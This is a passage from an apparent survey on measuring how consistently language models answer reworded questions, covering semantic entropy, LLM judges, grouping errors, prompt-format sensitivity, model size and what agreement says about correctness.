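McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that ten samples usually give too low a semantic entropy because rare meanings don't appear. They borrowed a correction that ecologists use to account for species they haven't seen. If n answers fall into k groups by meaning, and f₁ of those groups contain a single answer, the estimated number of meanings is kn/(n − f₁). For example, if ten answers fall into four groups and two of those groups contain one answer each, the estimate is five meanings. In a ranking of 11 methods for spotting wrong answers,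 ordinary semantic entropy was somewhere between seventh and last, while two estimates of the number of meanings were among the top four.

The same bias usually exaggerates the effect of wording, because the entropy within each wording is estimated from fewer answers than the pooled entropy and so tends to be too low by a larger amount.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that the main problem is how answers are compared. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, half of them with questions about images, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.610. On one set of questions it was 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. When two correct answers differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a longer sentence, the entailment model gave them an average similarity of only 0.29.

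They then trained a replacement on groups of three answers to the same question, two correct and one wrong. Training pulled the embeddings of the correct answers together and pushed the wrong one away. With this comparison and the same entropy formula, the average AUROC rose to 0.726, and on trivia questions it rose from 0.577 to 0.840. The replacement is an embedding model, so embeddings can compare facts fairly well if they are trained to. The model also takes the question as input, but this helped only slightly. With a related score, removing the question lowered the average AUROC from 0.759 to 0.742.

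The 0.610 is not directly comparable with the 0.790 in *Nature*, because Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment between sentence-length answers and tested different models. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) got 0.696 to 0.774 on two newer models. However, the score is no better than chance when every answer falls into one group.

### Comparing the rules behind moral answers

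Two pieces of moral advice can differ in almost every sentence and still rest on the same principle. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) tried to compare the principles directly. They used a language model to write five paraphrases of each moral question, collected an answer to each, and had a model state the "rule of thumb" behind every answer. In one example from their instructions, the question is when a losing battle is worth fighting, the answer is never, and the rule is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win."

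SaGE embeds each rule and adds up the rule's cosine similarities to all the rules in the set. It then divides these sums by their total to get weights that add up to one. The score combines the entropy of these weights with the average cosine similarity.

The entropy adds very little. If four of five rules are identical and the fifth has a cosine of 0 with them, the weights are 4/17 for each of the four and 1/17 for the fifth. Their entropy is still 95 percent of the maximum, so the score mostly follows the average cosine. (The formula as printed also gives values above 1 whenever the similarities are positive, while every reported score is below 0.7, so the actual calculation must have been different.)

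SaGE therefore has the same main weaknesses as embedding similarity. A rule and its negation can have similar embeddings, and an average can hide one odd rule. Extracting rules also adds a source of error, because the model that writes them may add an idea that wasn't in the answer, as in the remark about cowardice. Two answers can also share a rule but reach opposite verdicts, for example if both say that honesty matters but only one recommends telling the truth.

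SaGE's correlation with human judgments was 0.592 when it compared rules, modestly higher than its 0.561 when it compared the answers themselves and BERTScore's 0.527 on the rules. Comparing rules instead of answers also changed which of the 11 models ranked as most consistent, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama-2-13b.

### Asking a model for a score

A more flexible method is to give two answers to a language model and ask how similar they are. Sotic and Kamps (2025), in *University of Amsterdam at the CLEF 2025 Eloquent Track*, did this with 15 questions about values, such as whether honesty matters more than politeness. They rewrote each question in nine styles, including polite, aggressive and jargon-heavy ones. GPT-4.1 answered every version, then rated how similar each answer was to its answer to the original question, from 0 (completely different) to 5 (same meaning).

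GPT-4.1 also rated whether the rewritten questions still asked the same thing. The average for each style was between 4.3 and 5.0 for the questions but only 3.1 to 3.7 for the answers. This gap suggests that style has a large effect, but the study has no ratings for a second answer to the unchanged question, so some of the gap could come from sampling or from the judge rarely giving long texts a 5. Sotic and Kamps warn that using one model to both write and judge the answers could bias the scores.

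Differences between styles are even less certain. Questions that assigned the model a persona averaged 3.67, and questions that encouraged quick intuition averaged 3.11. The gap is less than one and a half standard errors, given about 15 answers per style and the reported spread.

Readers also can't tell from a score of 3 what changed. Sotic and Kamps read all ten answers to one question that asked the model to rank six social values. The answer to the aggressive version changed the order and dropped the explanations, while the answer to the polite version described several sets of priorities and gave no single ranking. A user who only wanted to know which value came first would care much more about the changed order than the missing explanations. For a question like this, a tester could compare the rankings directly.

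### Grouping errors

Comparing each new answer with only one member of a group saves time, but it assumes that sameness is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Two-way entailment is transitive, but a model's judgments of it may not be, because the model sometimes makes mistakes.

Looser matching rules can break transitivity even when every verdict is right. For short factual claims, Farquhar and colleagues accepted a match if at least one answer entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Suppose a model is asked when a television service was launched and answers "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 October 1998". Each full date entails the year, but the two dates contradict each other, so the measured consistency depends on which answer comes first. If "1998" comes first, both dates match it and all three answers form one group, with an entropy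 of 0. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it, "3 October 1998" starts a new group, and the entropy is 0.92 bits.

The strict rule makes the opposite mistake of separating answers that should be grouped together. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and produced a false alarm, although the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking.

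Some researchers let an answer join a group if it matches any member, which makes long chains of answers more likely. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) does this and then breaks up large groups with a second algorithm. *HEDGE* (2025) merges linked answers but filters out contradictions. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) instead compares all pairs of answers and looks for the grouping that best fits the verdicts, so one wrong verdict has less influence.

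*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measured a related failure in judges that choose the better of two texts. Between 0.8 and 4.1 percent of triples formed a cycle, in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, but 33 to 50 percent of documents had at least one cycle. Judging whether two answers are the same is a different task, but a low average error rate could hide unreliable groups there too.

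The choice of cut-off also affects how well automatic grouping matches human judgment. McCabe and colleagues grouped answers by embedding and compared the results with a person's groups. On questions with several meanings, linking answers only when their cosine similarity was at least about 0.95 gave 82 percent agreement on pairs, while a threshold of 0.85 gave 66 percent. Entailment reached 84 to 85 percent without a similarity threshold, but it still has a hidden cut-off because the model must convert probabilities into a label. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this cut-off explicit by adding an answer to the best-matching group if the judged probability of a match is at least one half.

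### How reliable judges are

Strong judges now agree with people on about nine in ten single decisions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an audit in which judges grouped short factual answers with about 94 percent accuracy and made most of their errors on wordy refusals. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with human graders on 90 to 93 percent of answers. Agreement depends on the judge. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if two database entries describe the same thing. Kappa with human ratings was 0.743 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.871 for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 0.902 between two people.

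Judging a whole set of answers is harder than judging a pair. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), language-model judges scored the agreement within lists of five responses. Their scores matched the human experts' exactly on 66 percent of lists and were within one point on 91 percent. For comparison, placing five answers in one group requires comparing the first answer with each of the other four. If each comparison is right 90 percent of the time and errors are independent, all four are right 66 percent of the time.

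Judges are often too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's legal answers with official ones. For 10.8 percent of all answers, people accepted the answer but the judge rejected it, often because it was vague. The reverse happened for only 0.9 percent. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) likewise found that a small judge was more likely than a larger one to reject unusual rewordings.

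A tester can correct an agreement score for known error rates. Let a be the true share of matching pairs, m the share of true matches that the judge misses and f the share of non-matches that it accepts. The observed share is then:

o = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f, so a = (o − f)/(1 − m − f)

The legal judge missed 10.8 of the 72.0 percent of answers that people accepted, so m is 0.15. It accepted 0.9 of the 28.0 percent that people rejected, so f is about 0.03. With these error rates, a perfectly consistent model would score 0.85, and an observed score of 0.70 would mean a true agreement of about 0.82.

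The correction works only if the error rates hold for the answers being judged. *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026) proves that the best achievable precision in estimating semantic entropy changes when a judge's error rate depends on what the answers mean.

Error rates may also depend on the wording of the prompt. If a formal question gets a full sentence and a casual one gets only "Canberra", an entailment model that separates short answers from long ones will classify them as disagreeing even when both name the same city. Repeated answers to one prompt tend to share a style and match more easily, so the error looks the same as a real effect of wording. A good judge can avoid this error. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), a judge's verdicts on answers to 12 prompt templates closely matched the majority votes of human annotators.

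The judge's prompt can also affect its verdicts. A judge asked whether two answers mean the same thing may show the kind of bias toward "no" that Huang measured. On half the trials, the tester can instead ask whether the answers differ. The tester can also swap the order of the answers and include some pairs whose relation is known.

### Choosing a comparison

| Output | Suitable comparison | Main risk |
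|---|---|---|
| Labels and multiple choice | Exact match of the label or option text | Overlooking refusals |
| Short facts | Two-way entailment or a judge, with the question included | Different levels of detail |
| Long explanations | Claim-by-claim comparison | Treating omissions as contradictions |
| Mathematics | Algebraic or numerical check | Rounding and units |
| Code | Running both programs on the same inputs | Inputs that nobody tested |

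Two long explanations can agree on most points but not all, so a single yes-or-no judgment of whether they agree is rarely useful. Suppose the first contains five claims, the second contains eight, and they share four. The second then covers 80 percent of the first's claims, but the first covers only half of the second's. Claims that appear in only one explanation are less worrying than claims that conflict.

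*SLR-Eval* (2026) checks long responses against a list of criteria and marks each one as satisfied, unsatisfied or contradicted. On the simpler question of whether a criterion was satisfied, a language-model judge agreed with a human reviewer 89.9 percent of the time, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other.

If no list of criteria exists, a model can extract one from the answers. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split biographies into claims and write, for each claim, six questions it might answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and averaged the semantic entropies. Most errors came from poorly aimed questions.

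Mathematical answers can often be compared without a judge. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) counts two solutions as equivalent if their final answers are mathematically equal, whatever the reasoning. Software can check that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1 by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result to 0. Answers with units or chemical names are harder to compare, so *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses a model judge that may accept 6.69 for 6.7. A tolerance like this isn't transitive either. If numbers match when they differ by at most 0.05, then 6.66 matches 6.70 and 6.70 matches 6.74, but 6.66 doesn't match 6.74.

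Two programs can look different and do the same thing, so the tester should compare what they return. One different result proves that the programs are not equivalent, but identical results on a thousand inputs don't prove equivalence. For example, two sorting functions may agree on every list of numbers in the test and still differ on an empty list.

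## How much answers change with wording

In early tests, trivial changes to a prompt could drastically lower a model's score. When Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B varied by as much as 76 percentage points (*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*). Later studies usually find much smaller changes in average accuracy, partly because they score answers better. But average accuracy can stay steady even when many individual answers change, and results for some instructions still depend heavily on wording.

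### Rigid scoring and false instability

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring, not the models. They tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Ministral 8B, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models answered questions from six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. The templates varied the text around a question, such as the instruction and the layout of the options, but not the question itself.

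Many earlier studies scored multiple-choice answers by likelihood. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the option labels as the next token and counts the most probable label as its answer, without letting the model write a reply. This can record the wrong answer if the model would have started its reply with something other than a label. Suppose the right option is B. Under one prompt template, the model gives "B" a probability of 0.9 and gets credit. Under another, it gives 0.97 to "The", the start of "The answer is B", and only 0.002 to "A" and 0.001 to "B". The tester records A, although the model would have answered B.

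Hua and colleagues compared likelihood scoring with letting the model write freely and having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the reply matched the answer key. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25, about what guessing would achieve, to 0.90 across the prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When Gemini judged the replies, the average accuracy was 0.90 and the standard deviation was 0.005.

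Model rankings were also steadier with the judge than with likelihood scoring. Under likelihood scoring, changing the option labels from "A:" to "(1)" reversed the order of the four open models on ARC-Challenge. The average rank correlation between templates for those models was 0.30 with likelihood scoring and 0.92 with the judge. The correlation rose less on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, from 0.15 to 0.50. Adding the three commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because they beat the smaller models under nearly every template. With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so closely matched models can make a benchmark look unstable.

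Scoring by fixed rules can work well if the rules recognize equivalent answers. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Hua and colleagues used an algebraic check like the one described earlier, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with both this check and the judge. Judges can also add instability. The accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash's ARC-Challenge answers had a standard deviation of 0.020 across templates when the model judged them itself, and 0.005 when GPT-4o mini judged them.

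*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) reports a similar scoring mistake in its own experiments. On ARC-Challenge, the five main models were 70.5 to 89.7 percent accurate with ordinary prompts but only 9.8 to 19.8 percent accurate when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The scorer looked for the right letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line, so a reply ending in "So the answer is B" was marked wrong even when B was correct. Changing only the scorer removed most of the drop.

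Another of their results may have a similar cause. On SST-2, where the task is to label a sentence as positive or negative, the accuracy of a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 varied by 91.6 points across four prompts, so its lowest accuracy was at most 8.4 percent. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the scorer probably couldn't parse most of the replies to that prompt.

Some of the effect of formatting is real, however. In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied only the capitalization and spacing of labels like "Question:", which gave eight versions of each prompt. They counted a model as consistent on a question only if all eight answers matched. Even GPT-4o, the most consistent of their seven models overall, sometimes changed its answer. Adding or removing a space mattered about as much as changing the capitals, and the most disruptive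 change varied with the model and task.

Three graduate-level participants answered true/false questions in the same eight formats. Two changed their answers on 0 and 1.3 percent of the questions when the format changed. The third did so on 16.3 percent, but also changed answers on 23.8 percent when the format stayed the same. The comparison with models is a little unfair, because people can remember their earlier answers, while a model processes each prompt separately.

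### Stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, using the checked paraphrases described earlier. They tested 13 models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, two 8B Llama 3 models, Qwen 2.5 7B and six Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from two factual datasets, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH-500.

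Average accuracy across the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original questions and always within 7.3. Yet up to 47 percent of paraphrase sets contained conflicting labels. On GSM8K, where the only labels were "correct" and "incorrect", the figure was 47.6 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model and 15.1 percent for GPT-4.1.

The averages moved so little because changes in opposite directions canceled out. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. If a new wording turns 10 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, the model still scores 60, but its correctness changes on 20 questions. Question-level stability, meaning whether the answer to each question stays the same, therefore needs its own measurement.

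On TruthfulQA, Qwen 3 1.7B was 16.9 percent accurate both on the original wording and by majority vote over all wordings. But its majority label differed from its original label on 89 of 385 questions, a mismatch rate of 23.1 percent. The published rates imply that 22 answers went from correct to not correct and 22 went the other way. The remaining 45 moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted", so about half of the mismatches did not change whether the answer was correct.

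The same arithmetic explains how these results can be consistent with the tiny standard deviations that Hua and colleagues found. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and a model's correctness on 100 of them is a coin toss under each template. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25), or 5, so the standard deviation of accuracy is 5/1,000, or 0.005. This equals Gemma 2's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge, even though a tenth of the questions in this example are as unstable as possible.

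Human ratings from Hua and colleagues also show instability on single questions. People checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates:

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
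| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take these ratings as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness, but the ratings also mean that correctness changed at least once on more than a quarter of the questions. GPT-4.1 mini got only 15.7 percent of SimpleQA questions right in Faghih and colleagues' test, so the 88 percent for SimpleQA partly reflects answers that were consistently wrong. Two different wrong answers counted as the same, as with the correctness labels discussed earlier.

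The rates from the two studies aren't directly comparable because Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and layout, while Faghih and colleagues varied the question. Rewriting a question can change the clues that help a model recall a fact, and is also more likely to change its meaning by accident. Both studies support the conclusion that a benchmark's average score can be reliable even when many of the individual answers behind it are not.

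### Right every time, on average or at least once

Faghih and colleagues calculate three kinds of accuracy from each paraphrase set:

- **Accuracy on all wordings** is the share of questions that the model answers correctly every time.
- **Average accuracy** is the share of correct answers in each set, averaged over all questions.
- **Accuracy on at least one wording** is the share of questions that the model answers correctly at least once.

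| Model and dataset | Original wording | All wordings | Average | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 58.5% | 73.7% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 40.2% | 55.8% | 72.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 13.1% | 29.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 25.0% | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 7.6% | 17.4% | 31.0% |

Average accuracy is the best guide to what a user can expect when asking a question in one wording. The share of questions answered correctly in every wording is more relevant if different people must get the same right answer. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, that share is less than half the average accuracy.

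The reported share of conflicting sets may be too low. In the table, GPT-4.1 answered 85.7 percent of TruthfulQA questions correctly at least once and 58.5 percent correctly every time, so at least 27.2 percent of its sets must contain both correct and other answers. The share in the study's summary is 21.0 percent, though the two calculations may cover different sets of wordings.

Faghih and colleagues interpret accuracy on at least one wording as a measure of latent knowledge, facts that the model has learned but doesn't always retrieve. They argue that lucky guesses are rare in free-text answers. For example, a model that has learned only that the capital of France is a city still has thousands of cities to choose from.

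But a model rarely guesses among thousands of cities. If it knows that Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra are important Australian cities, a guess about the capital will be right fairly often. Greedy decoding doesn't rule this out, because each new wording can tip the choice toward a different city. If the chance of a lucky answer is g for each of n wordings and the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one lucky answer is:

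1 − (1 − g)ⁿ

If a model has an independent chance g of guessing correctly on each of nine wordings, its chance of getting at least one right is 61 percent for g = 0.1 and 87 percent for g = 0.2. GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least one paraphrase of 20.4 percent of the SimpleQA questions that it had failed in their original wording. With eight paraphrases, a 3 percent chance of guessing each one correctly would produce about the same rate. Scoring errors can also raise the rate, since each extra wording gives a judge another chance to accept a wrong answer.

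Counting how often a model answers each question correctly across different wordings makes it easier to separate knowledge from luck. If the model answers "Canberra" to six of nine wordings of a question about Australia's capital, it has probably learned something about the capital. If it answers "Canberra" only once and names eight different cities for the other wordings, the evidence is much weaker.

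Faghih and colleagues also tried to recover latent knowledge by asking models to paraphrase a question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but it often raised the share of wrong answers much more. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 percent correct and from 39.5 to 68.2 percent incorrect, because it declined far fewer questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19 to 15 percent, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, from 44 to 45 percent.

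### Whether rankings hold

Someone choosing between models may care more about how they rank than about their exact scores. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested 34 models on five paraphrases of each question from six multiple-choice benchmarks. The models ranged from the small Bloom 560M to Mistral Large and included one commercial model, GPT-4o mini.

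Most models did worse on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 scored lower than on the original questions, 5 scored about the same and 1 scored higher. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to between 15 and 30 percent of questions, depending on the benchmark.

The rankings barely changed, though. The researchers compared them using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so about 95 percent or more of the pairs kept their order. This is less surprising given that the models' average accuracies ranged from 24 to 87 percent. A drop of a few points can easily reverse two models that are 1 point apart, but it can't reverse two that are 30 points apart.

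Models may score lower on reworded questions because they saw the original questions during training and remembered the answers. Lunardi and colleagues found a slight tendency for more models to lose accuracy on older benchmarks, but it wasn't statistically significant with only six benchmarks. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorizing the original wording can't explain why models often fail on it and succeed on a paraphrase.

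Lunardi and colleagues took the most probable token as each model's answer, which is close to the scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize. Their results show signs of the same problem. Six models, including Falcon 7B and Gemma 7B, had almost identical accuracy on each of the six benchmarks, between 22 and 27 percent, as would happen if all six always picked the same option number. An updated version of Gemma 7B averaged 59 percent, so the older version's 24 percent is probably a poor measure of its knowledge.

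These six models may also have affected the measured relationship between consistency and accuracy. The correlation between the two was −0.51 among models with up to 15 billion parameters and 0.79 among larger models. If the six did always pick the same option, they were perfectly consistent but very inaccurate, which would help produce a negative correlation among small models even if the others showed none.

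### Model size

Larger models usually change their answers less often. In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B was more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B. Faghih and colleagues tested size with the Qwen 3 models, running each with and without reasoning. Reasoning here means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The table shows their mismatch rates, first without reasoning and then with it:

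| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4% | 21.9 → 20.0% | 17.7 → 12.5% | 23.3 → 11.5% |
| 1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7% | 23.1 → 17.7% | 11.4 → 7.2% | 11.9 → 1.6% |
| 4B | 20.3 → 18.8% | 19.0 → 10.9% | 5.7 → 3.8% | 7.3 → 3.0% |
| 8B | 16.3 → 20.2% | 15.7 → 8.0% | 4.8 → 2.8% | 8.4 → 2.2% |
| 14B | 16.3 → 19.2% | 11.7 → 9.9% | 3.3 → 3.1% | 5.6 → 2.9% |
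| 32B | 15.0 → 20.5% | 13.7 → 9.5% | 4.1 → 3.1% | 6.2 → 2.1% |

Without reasoning, larger models were generally more stable. The one big exception was the smallest model, which had the lowest mismatch on SimpleQA because it declined to answer 90 percent of the questions. On mathematics, some of the improvement in stability comes from higher accuracy alone, because a model that gets 95 percent of problems right has few wrong answers that a new wording could correct.

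Among small models of different families, size is a poor predictor of how much accuracy changes with the prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured the gap between best and worst accuracy over four prompts for each of ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. The correlation between size and this gap ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks and was never statistically significant. With only ten models, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to reach significance, so a moderate effect is still possible. But a smaller model can be much steadier than a larger one. On SST-2, the gap was 8.4 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and 50.0 points for Mistral 7B.

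Much of that variation came from the position of the instruction. When the task was to classify a single sentence, moving the instruction away from that sentence lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points for all five main models. The same change had little effect on longer reasoning questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest that models may treat a lone sentence as text to continue rather than classify, but they didn't test this.

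The claim that larger models are *less* stable appears in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* by de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026). They gave 19 science and mathematics problems to seven models, each in eight versions, and scored every solution by its embedding similarity to a reference solution. A solution counted as stable if this score changed by less than 0.05 from the score for the original problem. The stability rates support the claim for only one of the three families with models of two sizes:

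| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 (70B and 405B) | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | 27.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 3 (30B and 235B) | 79.6% | 69.7% |

Measured by the average size of the changes, however, the larger model did worse in the Hermes and Qwen families. The larger Hermes model's answers must have changed less often but by greater amounts. The study's text describes the larger gpt-oss model as less stable on several measures, but that model did better on all three stability measures in the study's results table.

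The method is also too weak to support a general conclusion about size. Two solutions with different final answers can be equally similar to the reference, as the exercise plans and car summaries discussed earlier suggest. Each model answered each version only once at temperature 0.7, so sampling noise could account for many of the changes. The percentages match 152 runs, or 19 problems in all eight versions, so they include a version with misleading comparisons that de Zarzà and colleagues say doesn't fully preserve the meaning.

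### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning helped the Qwen 3 models most on questions whose answers could be worked out. It lowered the mismatch rate for every size on TruthfulQA and both mathematics benchmarks, but raised it for four of the six sizes on SimpleQA, which asks about obscure facts. Longer reasoning can't supply a missing fact, such as a minor politician's birth date, and may lead to a different guess each time. The comparison is imperfect because Faghih and colleagues kept only answers on which their judges agreed, which left fewer questions for the reasoning runs.

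Kang and colleagues found that simply telling older models to think step by step did not improve consistency. When Lunardi and colleagues had models write five chains of reasoning and took a majority vote, consistency fell by about 7 percent.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another gave a detailed description of an expert instructor's method, and a third told the model to reply with only a letter. With these prompts, in that order, GPT-5 scored 98.8, 98.6 and 98.6 percent, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9, 98.0 and 97.8 percent.

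A failure to find a significant difference may just mean that a test was too small, so Ku also checked whether the differences were reliably below 2 points. They were in all nine comparisons each for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, but in none for two distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On a smaller test of 77 questions, the 8B model's accuracy rose from 53.2 to 70.1 percent between prompts, which looked like a large effect of wording. On the 1,037 questions, its scores were all between 61.7 and 63.2 percent.

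When accuracy is close to 100 percent, the average limits how many answers can change. GPT-5 got 1.2 percent of the questions wrong with one prompt and 1.4 percent wrong with another. Its correctness therefore changed on at most 2.6 percent of the questions, which would happen if it missed entirely different ones each time. For a model that is right 57 percent of the time with both prompts, the limit is 86 percent, so a steady average is almost no evidence of whether its correctness on individual questions stayed the same.

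Ku varied only the instructions, but rewording the question can still mislead a strong reasoning model. Yu and colleagues, in their search for harmful paraphrases described earlier, found that GPT-5 failed on at least one of five paraphrases for 14.6 percent of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally answered correctly.

### Newer models and other tasks

Wording can change the average a lot when it makes an instruction harder to follow. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 (with reasoning turned off), by asking for replies of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The main analysis leaves out two Gemini models that scored close to zero.

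The other eleven models gave the right number of words 49.2 percent of the time when told to "Answer using exactly N words", but only 18.7 percent when told to "Use no word count except N". Sampling noise can't explain this gap, because a separate run of the first wording gave 49.5 percent. Unlike changes to factual answers, most of these changes went in the same direction, so they didn't cancel out.

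Negative phrasing is only part of the problem. In a comparison of nine models, compliance fell from 54.9 to 36.7 percent when a positive instruction put the number at the end of the sentence, and was only slightly lower, at 33.8 percent, when the instruction began with "Avoid". "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" was also no harder for the models than the plain instruction.

The wording "Your answer should have no length other than N words" lowered compliance by 12.2 points. Five people all agreed that it required exactly N words, so ambiguity alone does not explain the drop. The effect was smaller when the target was less exact. Six models stayed within 8 to 12 words 89.4 percent of the time after a positive instruction and 80.6 percent of the time after one that began with "Avoid".

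These changes also affected rankings. The wording "Use no word count except N" reversed the order of 24.1 percent of the model pairs that weren't tied. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved to first. Many of these models were much closer together than the 34 that Lunardi and colleagues compared, so their order was easier to change.

Other tests of 2026 models are smaller or report only averages. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. Each model gave both wordings the same verdict in nine or ten of the pairs, with or without reasoning. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), 262 checked paraphrases produced no reliable shift in how often four models chose to protect a living being before an object.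 This is an average rate, so opposite changes on individual prompts could have canceled out.

Creative tasks seem much more sensitive to wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores the novelty of creatures that models invent for another planet. It tested six wordings of the prompt that differed only in details such as "imagine" or "picture" and "creature" or "organism". Across these wordings, the average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5, from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra and from 3.20 to 5.40 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of the three models ranked first, alone or tied, under at least two wordings. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each model wrote only ten responses to each reworded prompt.

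## How well agreement predicts a correct answer

Agreement is evidence of correctness because most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that has learned the capital of Australia should answer "Canberra" every time, while a model that is guessing may answer Sydney, then Melbourne, then Perth. Agreement is weaker evidence when wrong answers also agree often.

### What a unanimous answer is worth

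Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and a tester collects several answers to each question. The answers are unanimous on 90 percent of the questions the model gets right and 30 percent of those it gets wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, 540 have a unanimous right answer and 120 have a unanimous wrong one, so a unanimous answer is right about 82 percent of the time (540/660).

If wrong answers are instead unanimous 70 percent of the time, there are 280 unanimous wrong answers rather than 120. A unanimous answer is then right only 540/820 = 66 percent of the time, barely better than the 60 percent the tester could have assumed without looking at agreement. Yet this model looks more consistent, because 820 of its 1,000 questions get unanimous answers instead of 660.

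Bayes' rule gives the same results in terms of odds:

odds of being right after unanimity = odds before × P(unanimous if right) / P(unanimous if wrong)

Before agreement is considered, the odds that the answer is correct are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Agreement raises them to 1.5 × 0.9/0.3 = 4.5 in the first case and 1.5 × 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.9 in the second. The fraction in each calculation is the likelihood ratio. When this ratio equals 1, agreement provides no evidence that the answer is correct. A tester needs a set of questions with known answers to calculate the ratio and can't work it out from agreement alone.

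Whether a unanimous answer is likely to be right also depends on the model's overall accuracy. If a model gets only 20 percent of questions right, a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds of a correct answer from 0.25 to 0.75, so a unanimous answer is still more likely wrong than right. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, asked models each multiple-choice question ten times. Small models typically answered 50 to 85 percent of the questions consistently. At low temperatures, a model's accuracy on those questions rose and fell with its overall accuracy. This is partly inevitable, because at very low temperatures nearly every answer repeats and the two accuracies are almost equal.

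### Majority voting

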